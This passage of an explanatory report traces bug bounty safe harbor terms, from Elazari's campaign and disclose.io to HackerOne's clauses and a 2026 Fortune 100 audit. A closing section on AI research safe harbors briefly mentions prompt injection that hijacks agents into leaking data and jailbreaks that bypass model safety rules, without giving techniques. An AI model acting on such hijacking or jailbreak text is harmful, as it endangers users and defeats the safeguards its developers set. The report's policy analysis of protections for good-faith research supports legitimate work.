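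Bugcrowd also made it easier to see which programs offered protection. Since 2013 it had kept "The List", a public directory of bug bounty programs and disclosure policies. In January 2019, Bugcrowd moved the underlying database to disclose.io, opened it to outside contributors and added a column showing whether a program had a full or partial safe harbor. It hoped this would start a "race-to-the-top", the phrase Elazari had used for competition over terms. By May, researchers could filter the directory for programs with a safe harbor, and the community had added 35 entries, though these did not necessarily represent new safe harbors.

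### Elazari's share of the credit

The best evidence that Elazari changed companies' minds is what the companies themselves wrote. Mozilla thanked her for bringing the issue to its attention, and thanked Dropbox for its leadership. Dodge (2019) was more explicit in *Atlassian Adopts Bug Bounty Safe Harbor to Further Enable Researchers*, writing that Atlassian was "thrilled by and thankful for" her research and the #legalbugbounty movement. Neither company had an obvious reason to single out a doctoral student who had not influenced it, though companies can be generous with thanks in such posts. The evidence for Dropbox is weaker, because it depends on CyberScoop's report of her lobbying and at most supports crediting her with the DMCA pledge.

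GitHub's February 2019 safe harbor terms derive from Elazari's repository. But GitHub also credited disclose.io and Dropbox as models, and it presented its heavily modified version as a standard that other organizations could copy. By then a company could take its wording from Dropbox, disclose.io or GitHub. Elazari had wanted companies to settle on one text, and the campaign was doing less well at that than at spreading safe harbors in general.

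Much of the substance of Elazari's campaign predated it. The Justice Department had written the authorization statement at the center of these policies, and Bugcrowd and CipherLaw had their own framework. Some HackerOne programs already promised not to sue in January 2016, and Elazari acknowledged in 2017 that some organizations, including government bodies, had committed not to pursue hackers who stayed in scope. Her distinctive contribution was to show how the rest of a company's contracts could undermine such promises, to press for protection from DMCA claims as well as CFAA claims, and to keep a public list of who had acted.

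Bugcrowd was mainly responsible for spreading the terms through defaults. It had the customers and controlled the briefs, while Elazari had neither. She may still have made Bugcrowd's decision to adopt the default easier. When Bugcrowd announced it, the company named her and its founder, Casey Ellis, as leaders of the movement that had produced disclose.io. Ellis already had his own framework, so Bugcrowd might have adopted something similar without her, though perhaps later or without the DMCA language.

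On launch day, the technology news site TNW described disclose.io as a Bugcrowd project and did not mention Elazari. HackerOne later credited both #legalbugbounty and disclose.io in its explanation of safe harbor, but by 2026 it named only disclose.io.

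## How far the standard had spread by 2026

On May 19, 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Under the department's definition, researchers must access the computer solely for that purpose and use the findings primarily to improve the safety of the type of device or service they accessed. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge, and must inform the deputy attorney general before charging a case against that section's advice.

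The policy also reduces one of the contractual risks, because violating an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. This partly addresses a fear that some researchers raised in interviews with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Companies can still sue, so a researcher worried about a lawsuit still needs the company's promise not to sue. States can also still prosecute, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that some state anti-hacking laws are even broader than the CFAA. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* pointed out that it is unclear how much the policy changed in practice. The department said it had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith security research.

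A legislature can protect researchers more broadly than a prosecutor or a company can. Since February 2023, Belgian law has protected people who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission, provided they have no intent to defraud or cause harm, do no more than necessary, and report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center. The law can cover research on a hosting company's servers, or on the systems of a company that has never written a disclosure policy, whereas a safe harbor clause binds only the organization that adopts it. But the protection applies only in Belgium, and researchers need the center's consent before publishing.

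### HackerOne's rival text

On November 16, 2022, HackerOne (2022) launched its own standard clause, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. It repeats the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research almost word for word. Programs that adopt it replace their existing safe harbor statement, and researchers can filter their searches to find those programs. According to The Daily Swig, the first adopters included KAYAK, GitLab and Yahoo, whose terms Elazari had criticized in 2017.

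HackerOne later made the clause the default for new programs, which have to contact its staff to opt out. Older programs can turn it on in their settings.

HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* offers much the same protection as the disclose.io clause. Both treat research as authorized, waive conflicting terms of service and commit the organization to vouching for the researcher if someone else takes legal action. The main difference is that HackerOne's text, like disclose.io's shorter version, covers researchers who tried in good faith to follow the guidelines but broke them by mistake.

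HackerOne's text is less explicit about the law. It promises not to take legal action, including over bypassed technical protections, but doesn't mention anti-hacking or anti-circumvention laws. It also promises not to report the researcher, but lacks disclose.io's promise not to support other people's legal action. It leaves out the instruction to comply with all applicable laws. HackerOne's terms apply only "while this program is active," and don't specify whether a program that has paused submissions counts as active.

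### The June 2026 audit

disclose.io rates organizations on a six-level scale. It had earlier leaned on a yes-or-no label for safe harbor language, which, according to its blog post *The disclose.io Maturity Model*, hid how far most programs were from offering any. In June 2026, diostatus (2026), an audit that shares the scale's short name, applied it to the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. The table combines the levels in *The disclose.io Maturity Model* with a count of the grades in the June 21 snapshot.

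| Level | What the company publishes | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No contact or policy | 28 |
| 1 | A way to reach someone, such as a contact file on its website | 12 |
| 2 | A policy and a reporting channel, without legal protection | 26 |
| 3 | A promise not to take legal action (partial safe harbor) | 25 |
| 4 | Authorization to test, with legal exemptions (full safe harbor) | 9 |
| 5 | Full safe harbor and a public timeline for disclosing flaws | 0 |

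By these grades, about a third of the companies offered some safe harbor, and fewer than one in ten offered a full one.

Meta, Walmart and Citigroup offer researchers different levels of protection. Meta's bug bounty terms authorize testing of in-scope systems under the CFAA, rule out DMCA claims for bypassing technical protections and waive any conflicting terms of service. Walmart promises not to sue researchers who follow its policy or suspend their accounts, but doesn't authorize the testing. Citigroup accepts reports about any asset it owns, but tells researchers not to read the program as "encouragement or permission" to hack and says that "Citi does not waive any rights or claims". Its program is on Bugcrowd, whose generic safe harbor badge could badly mislead a researcher who relied on it, and diostatus gave Citigroup's own text priority over the badge.

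The nine companies with a full safe harbor do not all use the same text. Procter & Gamble and TIAA, a retirement services company, use disclose.io's wording. Caterpillar uses HackerOne's, although diostatus lists it as disclose.io's. Prudential authorizes research under the CFAA, the DMCA and California Penal Code 502(c), the same combination as in Elazari's 2018 slides. Comcast's program has Bugcrowd's "full" rating. Meta, General Motors, Tesla and Boeing have their own versions. The terms are broadly similar, but a researcher would still have to read each company's.

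Copying a standard text can cause problems too. The audit also graded 100 Australian companies, and rated the banks Westpac and Macquarie as offering full safe harbor for using an older version of the disclose.io language. That version authorizes research under the CFAA "and/or similar state laws" and exempts it from the DMCA. Both are US statutes, so a researcher in Sydney would have to argue that the authorization extends to Australian law. The current disclose.io clause avoids this problem because it doesn't name any country's statutes.

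### Checking the grades

A version of the audit dated June 20 reported only one company at full safe harbor, Procter & Gamble. The count rose to nine the next day because of better checking. In the earlier version, diostatus graded only 22 companies from the text of their policies. It graded the others from the disclose.io directory or by whether it could find a reporting channel, partly because it couldn't read policies hosted on platforms as plain text. Seven of the eight companies added at full safe harbor had not had their policy text graded before, including Prudential, TIAA and General Motors, which had been at level 0. The eighth, Boeing, moved from partial to full based on the same quotations.

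The June 21 grades also contain errors. For Microsoft, diostatus graded a page with "bounty-safe-harbor" in its address and assigned level 2, which means no legal protection. That page is now a landing page where Microsoft mentions its legal safe harbor but doesn't give the terms. The terms are in its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, where Microsoft treats research that follows the policy as authorized under the CFAA, the DMCA and state computer crime law, and waives DMCA claims and conflicting site policies. These terms meet the standard for level 4.

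A weaker safe harbor at the time of the audit seems unlikely to explain the grade, although Microsoft last updated its bounty terms after the audit, on November 20, 2026. The passages diostatus quoted from the landing page in June already referred to a "Microsoft Bounty Legal Safe Harbor". When Microsoft opened its Azure Security Lab in 2019, Windows Central's *Microsoft inviting select users to 'come and do their worst'* also reported a formal commitment to safe harbor principles.

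Microsoft's text appears to descend from Elazari's template. It lists the same laws as her 2018 addition, but with Washington State's statute in place of California's. Its limits on sharing reports with third parties, and the "sole right" to decide whether a violation was accidental, match GitHub's terms. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, had started from her repository when writing those terms.

IBM received a level 1 rating for having a contact file. But in February 2025 it had published a safe harbor policy in which it authorizes good-faith research, promises not to pursue legal action and waives conflicting terms (IBM, 2025). The policy doesn't mention anti-circumvention law, so it may fall short of level 4, but it is at least a partial safe harbor.

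Other mistakes are visible in the audit itself. It graded Nationwide, a US insurer, from the website of an unrelated British company. Phillips 66 is at level 0 even though diostatus confirmed that the company had a live program on HackerOne. Diostatus couldn't read that program's policy. Tesla is at level 4, but according to its note it belongs at level 3, because researchers must register in advance and the policy doesn't waive Tesla's terms of service. Lockheed Martin is at level 3, but its note contains an argument for level 5.

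The partial safe harbor group is the least consistent. According to *Level 3 — Partial Safe Harbor*, a company at this level has not explicitly authorized testing. But in the policies the audit quotes, nine of the 25 companies, including Wells Fargo, UPS and Ford, consider research that follows their policy "authorized" and promise not to sue. They fell short of level 4 because they didn't include enough of the exemptions, but a researcher facing a CFAA claim would be much better off with one of these policies than with Walmart's.

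At the other extreme, the entries for FedEx, Albertsons and Travelers quote only a promise not to sue from Synack, the platform that runs their programs. That doesn't stop the companies themselves from suing, so these three grades look too generous.

Counting Microsoft as full and Tesla as partial would leave the level 4 total at nine, but authorization was about twice as common as level 4 policies. Nine partial policies also grant it, as do Microsoft's and IBM's, bringing the number of companies that authorize research to 20 of the 100.

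### Why the counts can't be compared

The 21 adopters in August 2018 and the nine companies in 2026 come from different samples, so they don't show a decline. Elazari listed organizations that had adopted the terms, wherever she found them. The 2026 count covers the Fortune 100, which is chosen by revenue and includes oil refiners, grocers and insurers that may never have dealt with an outside researcher. It leaves out early adopters such as Dropbox and Mozilla. Measuring change would require grading the same companies by the same criteria in both years.

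Platform figures have the opposite bias, because every organization on a platform has already decided to invite reports. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated hacking tool, counted 590 programs visible to an ordinary researcher account on May 6. Of these, 171 (29%) had adopted the Gold Standard Safe Harbor. Most of the others must have predated the default or opted out of it.

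pwnkit inferred that the remaining programs relied on weaker language of their own. The data don't establish this, because they record only whether a program adopted HackerOne's text. A program with an equally strong clause from disclose.io would count as a non-adopter. The Fortune 100 audit has the advantage of grading any wording, and 60 of its companies had at least a public policy. Of those 60, 34 (57%) offered some safe harbor and nine (15%) a full one. This is a fairer comparison with a platform than the share of all 100 companies, but these are still much larger organizations than most of HackerOne's customers.

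Adopting a safe harbor also doesn't expand what a program allows. In pwnkit's keyword search, 131 of the 590 policies banned automated tools and only two explicitly permitted them. A researcher who runs an automated scanner against a program that bans it could have trouble showing a good-faith effort to comply, even if the program displays a safe harbor badge.

### Safe harbors for AI research

Elazari's August 2018 talk, *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*, suggests an early interest in extending bounties from security flaws to faults in algorithms. The conference record gives only the title, so there is little basis for crediting the talk with the later AI terms.

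By 2024, researchers who tested AI models had a problem much like the one Elazari had found in bug bounty contracts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a proposal to the US Congress, said that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research on the safety of their models. A company could sue researchers who did this work or close their accounts. Losing an account is a serious threat because a hosted model is usually accessible only through an account the developer controls. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor.

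Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to pass a law protecting research on generative AI platforms, and to extend a Defense Department bug bounty from security flaws to unsafe model behavior. They reported that several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. In a talk called *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre also argued for a voluntary commitment by companies, and said researchers feared that testing a company would hurt their chances of getting a job there. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

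On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced another standard clause, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers against third-party claims. The clause covers only AI systems that the organization owns or controls.

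The Gold Standard text protects testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability," and many faults in AI systems don't clearly fit that description. For example, a researcher might use an ordinary account to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or can be prompted to bypass its safety rules. The researcher hasn't broken into anything, and the chatbot may have no security flaw in the usual sense, but the test may well violate the company's usage policy. HackerOne's AI clause is meant to cover this kind of work, including tests of a model's behavior, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, saw the same gap in the Justice Department's 2022 policy, which she said "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research," according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

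Microsoft's terms leave some of this uncertainty. Its guidelines list content-related AI issues as generally ineligible for a bounty, though researchers can still report them as "AI derived harm". A test that is ineligible for payment isn't necessarily unauthorized, but a cautious researcher would want written confirmation that it is authorized.

The AI clause addresses account closures only indirectly. If a company has waived the rule that a researcher broke, it has less reason to close the researcher's account. But HackerOne's announcement contains no express promise to leave accounts open, although Walmart's much weaker policy has one. A program must also turn the AI clause on, and doing so doesn't bring into scope any AI system the program hasn't already listed.

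It is unclear whether any leading AI developer had adopted HackerOne's AI clause by late 2026. The announcement names no adopters. It lists Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among HackerOne's customers, but this is weak evidence of adoption because Uber is on the same list, and diostatus found that Uber hadn't put HackerOne's older clause into its policy.

Anthropic's own disclosure policy, which CyberScoop examined in January, defined good-faith research as testing information systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. Anthropic told researchers to do only the minimum needed to prove a vulnerability existed. It supported their right to publish but asked to coordinate the timing. These terms suit a conventional security test better than a study of how often a model gives harmful answers.

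OpenAI has moved further toward paying for safety research. On March 25, 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of proprietary information and ways around OpenAI's account restrictions. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are out of scope. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it can take specific steps to fix them.

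OpenAI handles some jailbreak research through private programs instead. For its biology bounty, it selects applicants and requires them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. These applicants at least know about the condition before they begin, unlike Finisterre in his dispute with DJI. But a researcher who wants to test a model independently and publish the results can't use this route.

A bounty's scope determines what the company will pay for, but legal protection depends on separate wording. On its general disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but does not authorize testing or promise not to take legal action. It refers researchers to the bug bounty program for detailed rules, so any legal protection would have to come from that program's terms.
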